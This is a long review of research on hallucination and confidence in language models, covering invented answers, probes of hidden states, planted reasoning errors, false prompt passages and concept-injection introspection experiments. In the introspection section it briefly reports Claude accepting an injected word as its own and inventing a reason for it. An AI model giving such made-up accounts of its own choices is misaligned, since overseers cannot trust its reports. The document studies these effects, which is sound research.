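Later studies show that declining by default is far from universal. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognised names. Some models often declined to answer when a name was little known, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography.

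Familiarity also can't explain every invented answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up people, companies, stars and landmarks. The models should have declined every question, but they often answered. One model answered "Scorpius" when asked which constellation the invented star Bolo-03459 belongs to.

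How often they did this depended on the type of fact. Lu and colleagues suspected that some facts are easy to make up because the model has a simple general rule for them. To test this, they took real examples of each type and fitted a rule that predicts the activations for the answer, o, from the activations for the subject, s:

ô = W · s + b

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, both fitted separately for each type of fact. The measure of how well the rule worked was how much closer, in cosine similarity, the prediction ô was to the true o than s was. The rule worked well for the country a landmark is in and less well for a company's chief executive. Across 15 types of fact, the models made up more answers where the rule worked better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This relationship also held in a model with 123 billion parameters.

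Lu and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Some types of fact have few possible answers, which could make guessing easier whatever rule the model uses. They still found a link after controlling for the number of possible answers, but couldn't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, an answer can be easy for a model to produce even when it has no information about the subject, so ease of production is a poor sign of knowledge.

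Another study complicates the idea that models decline by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before a model starts writing, they compared the raw score of its most likely first word for an answer with that of its most likely first word for declining:

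margin = best answering score − best declining score

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and this matched its behaviour 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the margin to a small set of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push towards declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The order is almost the opposite in Claude, where declining comes first and a familiar name overrides it. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and mostly different kinds of question.

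The components also contained information that the final margin lost. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately was 12 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to answer, and it cut wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. So a model can have usable internal evidence that it should decline and still answer. But the study covers only questions without an available answer, and doesn't show that the same evidence exists when a model gives a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

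### Detecting false statements and detecting a model's own mistakes

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) appears to contradict Cheang and colleagues. Aiersilan trained probes on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, stored at reduced numerical precision to fit on a home computer. The probes distinguished simple true statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris", from false ones, such as the same sentence with "Berlin", with an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common misconceptions, the best probes reached 0.91 to 0.93.

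The difference is that the models read answers Aiersilan took from the datasets instead of producing their own. If a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, "Berlin" conflicts with what it has stored, and a probe can detect the conflict. When a model itself answers "Chicago", its stored association agrees with the answer, so there may be no conflict to detect.

The near-perfect scores also come from an easy test. The dataset of simple statements contains 400 items but covers only 78 facts, so each fact appears about five times on average. Items about the same fact seem to have been split between training and testing, so the probes had probably been trained on nearly every test fact. The reported scores are for the best of about 30 layers, and each probe was trained and tested on items from the same dataset.

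Measures based on sampled answers scored close to 0.5, but this is little evidence of how well they work. They use only the question, so their scores don't depend on whether the dataset supplied "Paris" or "Berlin" as the answer. Aiersilan makes the same point and expects these measures to do better when models write their own answers.

### Mistakes made with the right facts available

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes that models make on 2,925 questions. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, except for one decisive detail. In the paper's example, the scientists are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The answer must be Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because he is so strongly linked to special relativity.

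They also asked each model separately about the decisive detail for each scientist, to check whether it had the facts it needed. The table shows the results when the models wrote little or no reasoning. Confidence is the model's average stated confidence, out of 100.

| Model | Wrong answers | Share of these with both facts right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
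| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37% | 55% | 85 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 61% | 72 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 58% | 91 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 78% | 97 | 76 |

The models had both facts right in 36% to 80% of their mistakes across the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6% and DeepSeek's to 11%, but hardly helped GPT and slightly hurt Gemini. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations produced no mistakes. The models could compare the two scientists when given the facts, but often failed to use them from memory.

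The share of mistakes made despite knowledge is probably somewhat overestimated, because the separate questions were true-or-false and a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Knowing the facts also helped a good deal. Claude, with little reasoning, was wrong on 19% of questions when it had both facts right and on 40% when it didn't.

Fame alone doesn't explain these mistakes. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer mistakes on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues think the mistakes come from a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field. That is compatible with the popularity results for LLaMA, where a model had more associations, both true and false, to draw on for more famous subjects.

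The pattern also appears in everyday questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 such questions, the four models' error rates ranged from 4% to 36%. Hu and colleagues suggest that models follow whichever association was most common in training, but they observed only the models' answers and couldn't measure the training data.

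They also retested the kind of probe that had scored almost perfectly on simple statements. The probe's AUROC was only 0.65 on the scientist questions, with answers that Llama-3.1-8B had produced itself, and 0.73 on questions where the model had both facts right. Measures based on sampled answers scored between 0.53 and 0.58, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. The scientist questions are also harder than the simple statements, so not all of the drop comes from testing the model on its own mistakes.

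A separate fact-checking model, given the profiles of both scientists, detected the same mistakes with an AUROC of 0.99. The probes lacked this evidence, so the comparison isn't even, but the result shows that a checker with the right documents can easily recognise the mistakes.

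## Does confidence fall when the model's working has been corrupted?

In experiments that corrupt a model's working, its confidence mostly does not fall. A model can be confident in a wrong answer caused by a false passage in its prompt, and small models express no doubt after a planted arithmetic mistake. Corrupting a model's working often changes its activations, but the change may not affect the model's stated confidence or indicate whether its final answer is wrong.

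Unlike false associations, corrupted working arises during the task, from an earlier mistake, a false premise or a direct change to the activations. How far confidence should fall depends on how much the corruption reduces accuracy. If a model gets 90% of problems right from clean working and 40% from corrupted working, its average confidence should drop from 0.9 to 0.4. If corruption lowers accuracy by only five points, confidence should hardly change.

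### Mistakes planted in arithmetic

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 word problems that take two to four steps. They then made corrupted copies in which one of the model's earlier steps has a wrong result that the later steps build on. With the clean versions, this gave 1,400 worked problems, or traces. There were five kinds of planted error: a result one too high, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and the wrong part of a percentage, such as 70% instead of 30%.

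The researchers tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. For each, they trained a probe to tell clean contexts from corrupted ones, then measured how well the same probe's score predicted whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

| Model | Detecting the planted error | Predicting a spoiled answer |
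|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

Without extended reasoning, none of the four models hedged in any of its 258 traces. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave the lowest or highest score on the scale. Goel and colleagues report that answers with the lowest and highest scores were wrong about equally often, but they don't give the rates.

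### Why detecting an error doesn't predict a failure

A model can recover from a planted error by going back to the numbers in the question. Suppose a probe detects corruption perfectly, giving a score of 0.05 to each of 100 clean traces and 0.95 to each of 100 corrupted ones. If the model recovers in 40 of the corrupted traces and fails in the other 60, the probe's AUROC for predicting failure among those 100 is 0.5, because they all have the same score.

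Such a probe could still improve confidence. If the model gets 90 of the clean problems right, a developer can turn the two scores into confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, which are calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.77 over all 200 answers. So detecting corruption is useful when corruption makes the model much less accurate.

Planted errors lowered accuracy only slightly in this experiment. The models without extended reasoning solved just 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and Goel and colleagues report that planted errors reduced this by 4 to 8 points. Their detailed figures for Qwen3-4B show an even smaller drop, from 29.1% to 27.9%. A calibrated confidence would therefore have fallen only slightly. The stated confidence was poor because it sat at the ends of the scale, both of which are far from a success rate of about a quarter.

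The near-chance scores for predicting failure are also weaker evidence than they look. Goel and colleagues count a failure only when the model solves the clean version of a problem and misses the corrupted one. Problems the model gets wrong both times count as non-failures, so most of the traces in that group also ended in a wrong answer. The probe had also learned to recognise corruption rather than failure, and one trained on correctness labels might detect a signal in the same activations that this one missed.

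It is also unclear how much the probe detected beyond the text. Goel and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.91 for a probe that averages over all the tokens before the first layer has processed them. The activations then contain only the tokens, so much of what the probe detects must be in the numbers and units in the text. However, probes trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, including results that were only one too high. This suggests that they had learned something more general than how each kind of error looks.

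Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm during the task. On 65 corrupted traces with Qwen2.5-3B, adding an instruction to recheck didn't change which answers were right. Making the model redo the suspect step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Generating several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four and made one wrong. Redoing the step removed the corruption in most cases, since the alarm then went off much less often, but a weak model can make a new mistake when it redoes its work.

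With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B did far worse, solving 12.8% of the clean problems and 1.2% of the corrupted ones. It wrote only about 90 tokens per answer on the corrupted problems, very few for extended reasoning, so its work may have been cut off. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reasoning models, or about any strong model that would normally solve such problems.

### A false passage in the prompt

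A false premise can do much more damage than these planted errors did. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that another model had rewritten to be plausible but wrong, sampling 15 answers each time. With the false passage, the models often answered wrongly in nearly all 15 samples, so output consistency would have been high.

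One analysis covered questions that a model mostly got right on its own and mostly got wrong when given the false passage. With the passage, the measured uncertainty was more concentrated at low values, most strongly in Gemma3-12B, although a conflict with the model's stored knowledge might be expected to raise uncertainty. A correct passage also lowered uncertainty on questions that the models had got wrong without it. Low uncertainty therefore showed that the model had a passage to rely on, whether or not the passage was true.

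The prompt explains part of this. Zhou and colleagues told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, as many commercial search assistants do. If the passage says that Obama was born in Chicago, "Chicago" is the right answer under that instruction, and a model's confidence in it can be justified. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is allowed to reject the passage.

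The measure of uncertainty is also unusual. It uses the model's K highest raw scores for the next token, a₁ to a_K, before the model turns them into probabilities:

uncertainty = K ÷ Σ (aₖ + 1)

With two raw scores of 10 and 8, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. With scores of 20 and 18, it is 0.05, but the probabilities are still about 88% and 12% because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the lowest values within each answer, which favours the easiest tokens. Their result shows that the model's internal evidence can still look strong when it is given false passages, but it doesn't measure how many percentage points the model's confidence rises.

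They then trained probes on correctness labels, but tested them on questions about trivia, misconceptions and mathematics, without accompanying passages. These tests don't show whether such a probe would detect an error copied from a false passage.

### A hidden change in a game

A model's representation of a situation can also become wrong when something changes that the model can't observe. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the enemy piece that secretly holds royal status. The king holds this status at first. From the fourth turn, each player may secretly pass it to another piece, and may do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, Joshi asked the model for a move and for the probability that each of several enemy pieces was the royal one. The software's log later showed which piece was royal.

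The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google. Joshi looked at captures of pieces to which the model had given a probability above 50%. None of 22 such captures took the royal piece in a first batch of games, and one of 40 did in a second batch, or 1 of 62 in all. Other models did better on much smaller samples:

| Model | Confident captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
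| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, longer answers allowed | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 | 4 |

With eight captures, an observed rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 79%, so only the difference between the first and last rows is clear. The choice of Flash-Lite also limits what the results show, since another benchmark ranked it the worst calibrated of 15 models, as Joshi notes.

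Joshi argues that the result reflects more than general overconfidence, because these confident captures accounted for 99.3% of the model's excess Brier score in the first batch. But much of that concentration would occur anyway because the Brier score squares each error, so a wrong guess at 0.8 confidence adds 0.64, while one at 0.1 adds only 0.01.

The task may have been close to impossible. The opponent was a simple program that moved its royal status at nearly random times. No method Joshi tried reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over all the enemy's pieces, not even a tracker built for the task with access to the game's internal state. This explains why the model couldn't find the royal piece, but not why it was confident. With 14 enemy pieces left and no useful clues, a calibrated model would give each about 7%.

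The stated probabilities don't seem to have guided most of the captures either. Of the 91 captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two candidates, only 24 were of a piece it had named. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two pieces, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third was royal. This would count as a success in a record of wins and losses. Joshi doesn't claim that the results carry over to anything outside the game. Without access to activations, the study also can't show whether the model's picture was out of date or had never been accurate.

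### Testing an answer by nudging the hidden state

Instead of waiting for something to disturb a model's working, a developer can disturb it on purpose. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, treat an answer that changes easily as less reliable. For each token of the answer, they take the last layer's hidden state h and find the direction d in which a small step lowers that token's probability fastest. They then take five steps of increasing size in that direction:

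h′ = h + ε·d, with ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20

After each step, the method recomputes the probabilities of the next token. A small classifier receives measurements such as the step size at which another token becomes the most likely, the gap between the top two tokens after a nudge, and the spread of the original probabilities. It learns from correctness labels how to turn these measurements into a confidence score.

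On exam-style questions, with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the method cut ECE by about 55% on average compared with the strongest earlier method. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.83 on the standard multiple-choice test, but only 0.66 to 0.71 on written answers. On written answers, an earlier method that fine-tunes the model did better for two of the four models.

The nudge comes after nearly all of the model's computation, so it measures how firmly the finished hidden state favours one token, without making the model recall the fact again or redo a calculation. Suppose "Chicago" has a raw score of 6 and "Honolulu" has 3, and each unit of nudge narrows the gap by 0.5. "Honolulu" catches up at a nudge of 6. If the scores were 4 and 3, a nudge of 2 would be enough. Like any readout, the method can't distinguish two answers with identical hidden states.

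Stability therefore helps rule out a shaky guess but does little to rule out a stable error. A model with a strong false association between Obama and Chicago may give the same answer after every nudge, and so may a model that has just read "Chicago" in a false passage. The classifier could learn from labels that some stable answers are wrong, but only if something else in its measurements distinguishes them from correct ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on hidden states carrying information about the model's certainty. They didn't sort mistakes by cause, so how well the method detects stable errors remains untested.

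Making the change earlier, in the model's input, can reveal more. A developer could ask the same question with and without the passage and compare the answers. In the experiment with false passages, this would have flagged the questions that the models got right on their own but wrong with the passage, as well as those where a correct passage fixed a wrong answer. A changed answer shows that the model relied on the passage, but someone still has to check whether the passage is true.

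### Do models notice a direct change to their activations?

Researchers can corrupt a model's working without changing the prompt. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with several Claude models. To isolate a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then injected the concept by adding the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

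At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. A report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that there had been none, because most injections went unreported. Detection also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

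An injection might push a model towards saying "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this push explained all of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's apparent accuracy at detecting injections, which reached 97%. The same injections made the model more likely to say that humans can breathe underwater, by just as much. A general push towards "yes" can't help a model identify which of ten sentences received the injection, however, and Llama did this correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

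Follow-up studies in 2026 suggest that models detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma3-27B answers "no" by default and that signs of a disturbance can switch this default off. A similar mechanism in Claude declines to answer unless a name is familiar. At a moderate injection strength, the model reported 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed a direction in its activations that promotes refusals, it reported 63.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. Separately, training one small set of added constants raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms.

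The base model couldn't do the task. It reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In another model, whose training checkpoints are public, the ability appeared only after training on preferences between answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this kind of training harmed calibration. A model can therefore get better at reporting a disturbance while its confidence in ordinary answers becomes less reliable.

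A model can detect a disturbance without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B reported 54% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Some of its reports were also doubtful, since at one setting where it did well, 29% of the time it said it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often than that.

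Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided judging free-form replies by asking three models which of ten marked tokens had received an injection, or whether none had. On average, the models chose the right token in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection and wrongly reported an injection in 11% to 37% of trials without one. These figures are somewhat inflated because the study used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. It also found that separate components control whether the model reports a change and where it locates the change. Resetting the reporting components could stop the model from naming a position even when the locating components still carried that information.

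These experiments measure whether a model reports an injection, not whether its confidence in an answer falls. An injected concept is also unrelated to the surrounding text, which may be why models can detect it. A false passage about Obama's birthplace fits the question, so a mechanism that reacts to unusual activations might not react to it.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the injection misled the model about itself. Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Claude was checking its answer against activations that Lindsey had changed.

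## Is a readout of internal states better than the confidence a model states?

On factual questions, a probe that reads a model's hidden states usually gives better confidence estimates than the model states. Part of the advantage arises because researchers train the probe on labels showing which answers were correct, but often don't use such labels to adjust the stated confidence. When they use labels for both, the two are about equally calibrated on familiar questions, though the probe is often still better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Much of that ranking comes from recognising which questions the model can answer, and simpler measures can do some of this without reading hidden states.

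### Building a correctness probe

A probe is essentially a weighted sum of activations, but its developer has to decide where to read them, how to label the answers and which questions to hold out for testing. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices in detail for its probes of Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Both models write out their reasoning, then an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.

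The researchers got labels by running each model on about 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and having a larger language model compare the answers with reference answers. They checked 700 samples by hand. About 73% of Qwen's answers were right.

They then compared seven places to read the activations, from the first token after the reasoning to the confidence score. The last token before the answer worked consistently well. At that point the model has finished reasoning but has not yet written its answer or final confidence.

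They fitted a separate probe at every layer. Qwen has 40 layers, and the best results came from a broad band between layers 21 and 27, so they used layer 24. A hidden state in Qwen contains 5,120 numbers, so the probe has 5,120 weights and fewer than 10,000 labels to fit them on. To keep it from fitting the labels by chance, they minimised

average cross-entropy loss + (1/C) × Σ wⱼ²

The second term penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. C and the layer were chosen using validation questions that were in neither the training set nor the test set. If a developer instead picks the probe with the highest test score out of several hundred, that score will be partly due to luck.

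The test used 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, with ten answers to each, and 1,000 questions from each of three other datasets. All ten answers to a question have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe could score well by memorizing which questions are hard.

### Better calibration with the same ranking

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B. This model was trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events, such as where a court hearing will take place. Its prompt usually includes several news articles. The test covered 3,020 forecasts on 302 questions.

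| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.758 |

The probe had half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence but ranked the forecasts no better. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time.

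A developer with labels could correct most of this by reporting 0.70 in place of 0.93 and 0.44 in place of 0.75, which would leave the order of the forecasts, and so the AUROC, unchanged. But Sarfati and colleagues compared the raw stated confidence with a probe fitted to tens of thousands of labelled forecasts. Their result shows that a readout fitted to labels is better calibrated than unadjusted stated confidence, but not that the hidden states contain more information about which forecasts are right. The hidden states might still contain more, since two rankings can have the same AUROC and disagree about individual forecasts.

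The choice of probe may also have slightly inflated its score. The researchers trained 756 probes across 36 layers, seven reading positions and three ways of combining tokens, and appear to have chosen layer 21 based on scores on the test questions.

In a separate test on competition mathematics, they did adjust stated confidence with labels, using isotonic regression. The model was a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. Its adjusted stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers better than the best alternative, which used token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

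The probe also ranked forecasts better in two general-purpose models that had not been trained for this forecasting task:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. On the 423 forecasts without a draft, the gain in AUROC fell to 0.055, and its confidence interval just included zero. A similar check on GLM-4.5-Air left a clear gain of 0.110. Training for forecasting may therefore have taught the Eternis model to state a ranking that the GLM models express less well.

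### When the probe also ranks better

Xi and colleagues made the comparison that the main forecasting test lacks. They adjusted stated confidence with labels from the same kind of question that they used for the probe. These are the results for Qwen on TriviaQA:

| Source of confidence | Fitted to labels | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
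| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | Yes | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 |

Rescaling stated confidence with labels made it as well calibrated as the probe, but the probe was still better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Assigning every answer a confidence of 73%, the average accuracy, would give a Brier score of about 0.198. Rescaled stated confidence lowers that score by about a third, and the probe lowers it by about three-fifths. Xi and colleagues argue that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, and rescaling can't change that.

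The adjustment also carried over poorly to the three other sets of factual questions, where adjusted stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe.

A probe with a high AUROC may still be poor at picking the right answer to a particular question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. For example, if a model answers "Honolulu" seven times and "Chicago" three times, the probe might give all ten answers a confidence near 0.7. That would help a user decide whether to check the answer, but wouldn't help them choose between the two cities.

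The probe also missed consistent mistakes. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues asked each question four times with the options in different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave it an average confidence of 0.67. The other sources of confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. Cheang and colleagues found the same weakness with false associations.

### Reading before and after the answer

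In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested whether a model's confidence improves once it has solved the problem. Kale asked each model for its chance of success, had it solve the problem, and then asked for the chance that its answer was right. In five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, probes read the model's internal state at the last token of each confidence prompt. Kale used 60% of the questions for training and 40% for testing, and used part of the training data to choose which layer to probe.

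| Type of question | Probe AUROC before answering | Probe AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.161 to 0.104. Stated confidence mostly improved too. Its average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.61 to 0.77 across GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude's AUROC on logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

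Measuring confidence after the model answers, rather than before, helps when working out the answer provides new information about the model's chance of being right. In the forecasting study, it provided little. Probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, stated nearly the same confidence when the researchers made it skip its reasoning.

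After the model answered, Kale's probes had a higher AUROC than its stated confidence by 0.10 on facts, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. Their ECE was also lower, by 0.17, 0.18 and 0.06, but that comparison gives the probes an advantage. Kale did not use labels to adjust the stated confidence, and selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Changing the proportion of right answers in this way can make well-calibrated stated confidence look miscalibrated, while the probe learns the new proportion from its training labels. The selection doesn't bias AUROC, so the gains in ranking are better evidence for the probes than the gains in ECE.

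Estimating confidence after the answer takes more than twice as much computation as estimating it before. Kale therefore trained a predictor on the hidden states before the answer to imitate the output of a probe that reads them afterwards. On factual questions, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.133, about half of the improvement gained by waiting until after the answer. It also did better than a probe trained directly on labels at the earlier point. This is probably because a label is only 1 or 0, while the later probe's output might be 0.7, which gives more information about the model's chance of answering similar questions correctly.

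Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, also read internal states while the model scores its own answer. They take the scores indicated by several middle layers instead of using only the final output, combine them into one distribution and calculate its average. If the distribution gives 60% to a score of 9 and 40% to a score of 4, the result is 7. They report better calibration than existing methods on a range of models and datasets.

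### Do hidden states add anything to simpler measures?

A probe can score well by detecting something that is also visible in the text. For example, long, hesitant reasoning may often end in a wrong answer, and a program can measure length and hesitation without access to the model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

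The researchers' text-only classifier used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of the sentences. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. They had decided in advance to require a gain of at least 0.05 over the text-only classifier before concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states. The gain was clearly above zero but below that threshold.

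Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions, so the hidden states held some information that the text features lacked. The probe may also have done worse than it could have, because in about half of the attempts the activations it used for the final step came from an earlier step.

A probe's measured advantage depends heavily on how strong the text-only classifier it is compared with is. Subhnil and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier did worse than their main one on the same eleven features. Xi and colleagues used a linear classifier with only four features: reasoning length, number of hesitations, token probability and stated confidence. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe, but a stronger classifier might have narrowed the gap.

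For GLM-4.5-Air, the forecasting study reports that the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the probe's signal. It reports no text-only comparison for the Eternis model, which was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompts mentioned the answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe on that model could do well partly by detecting whether the prompt contained the answer.

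Subhnil and colleagues also found that a calibrated probe can miss most failures caused by a single bad step. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some attempts it could do so from every point they tested. In others, a single step had ruined its chances. For the larger model, the probe gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of the attempts ruined by a single step, compared with 47% of those that were recoverable from every point. The probe could still be well calibrated overall because wrong answers were a minority.

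The cause may be the probe's training as much as the representation. A second probe, trained partly on how often the restarts succeeded, used the same hidden states and tended to score the ruined attempts lower than the recoverable ones. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

Other comparisons find similarly modest gains:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with features of the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty. Hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting a right answer by about three percentage points or less, which was within the noise. The paper argues that a model must represent its own decision to refuse, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world.
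- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a combination of measures taken from the output. AUROC rose by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, about whether an identifier exists in a database, it rose by less than 0.005. The identifier alone already gave Qwen an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement.
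- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, finds that controlling for the confidence in a model's output removes 60% of the probe's signal, on average across 14 models. Measures taken from the output could not recover the rest, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

A readout of hidden states can look strong because the measure it is compared with is weak. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their activations pointed in that direction. This detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's text. But that probability was a poor guide in these small models. In the three smallest, using it to choose between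 options gave the right answer on only 35% to 44% of multiple-choice science questions.

It is harder for a readout of internal states to outperform the best output-based measure. The October 2026 paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* reports that a direction in the hidden states scored below the best such measure, except on TruthfulQA.

These results are compatible with the large gain on TriviaQA. They come from different tasks and models, and factual recall may leave fewer clues in the text than long mathematical reasoning. But they mean that a probe's AUROC is weak evidence of the value of hidden states unless the test includes a good alternative that doesn't use them.

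### Putting the probe's confidence into words

Users of a commercial model usually can't read its hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore used distillation to teach the model to give better confidence estimates based on their probe. They sampled 20 answers to each training question, scored each answer with the probe, and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score.

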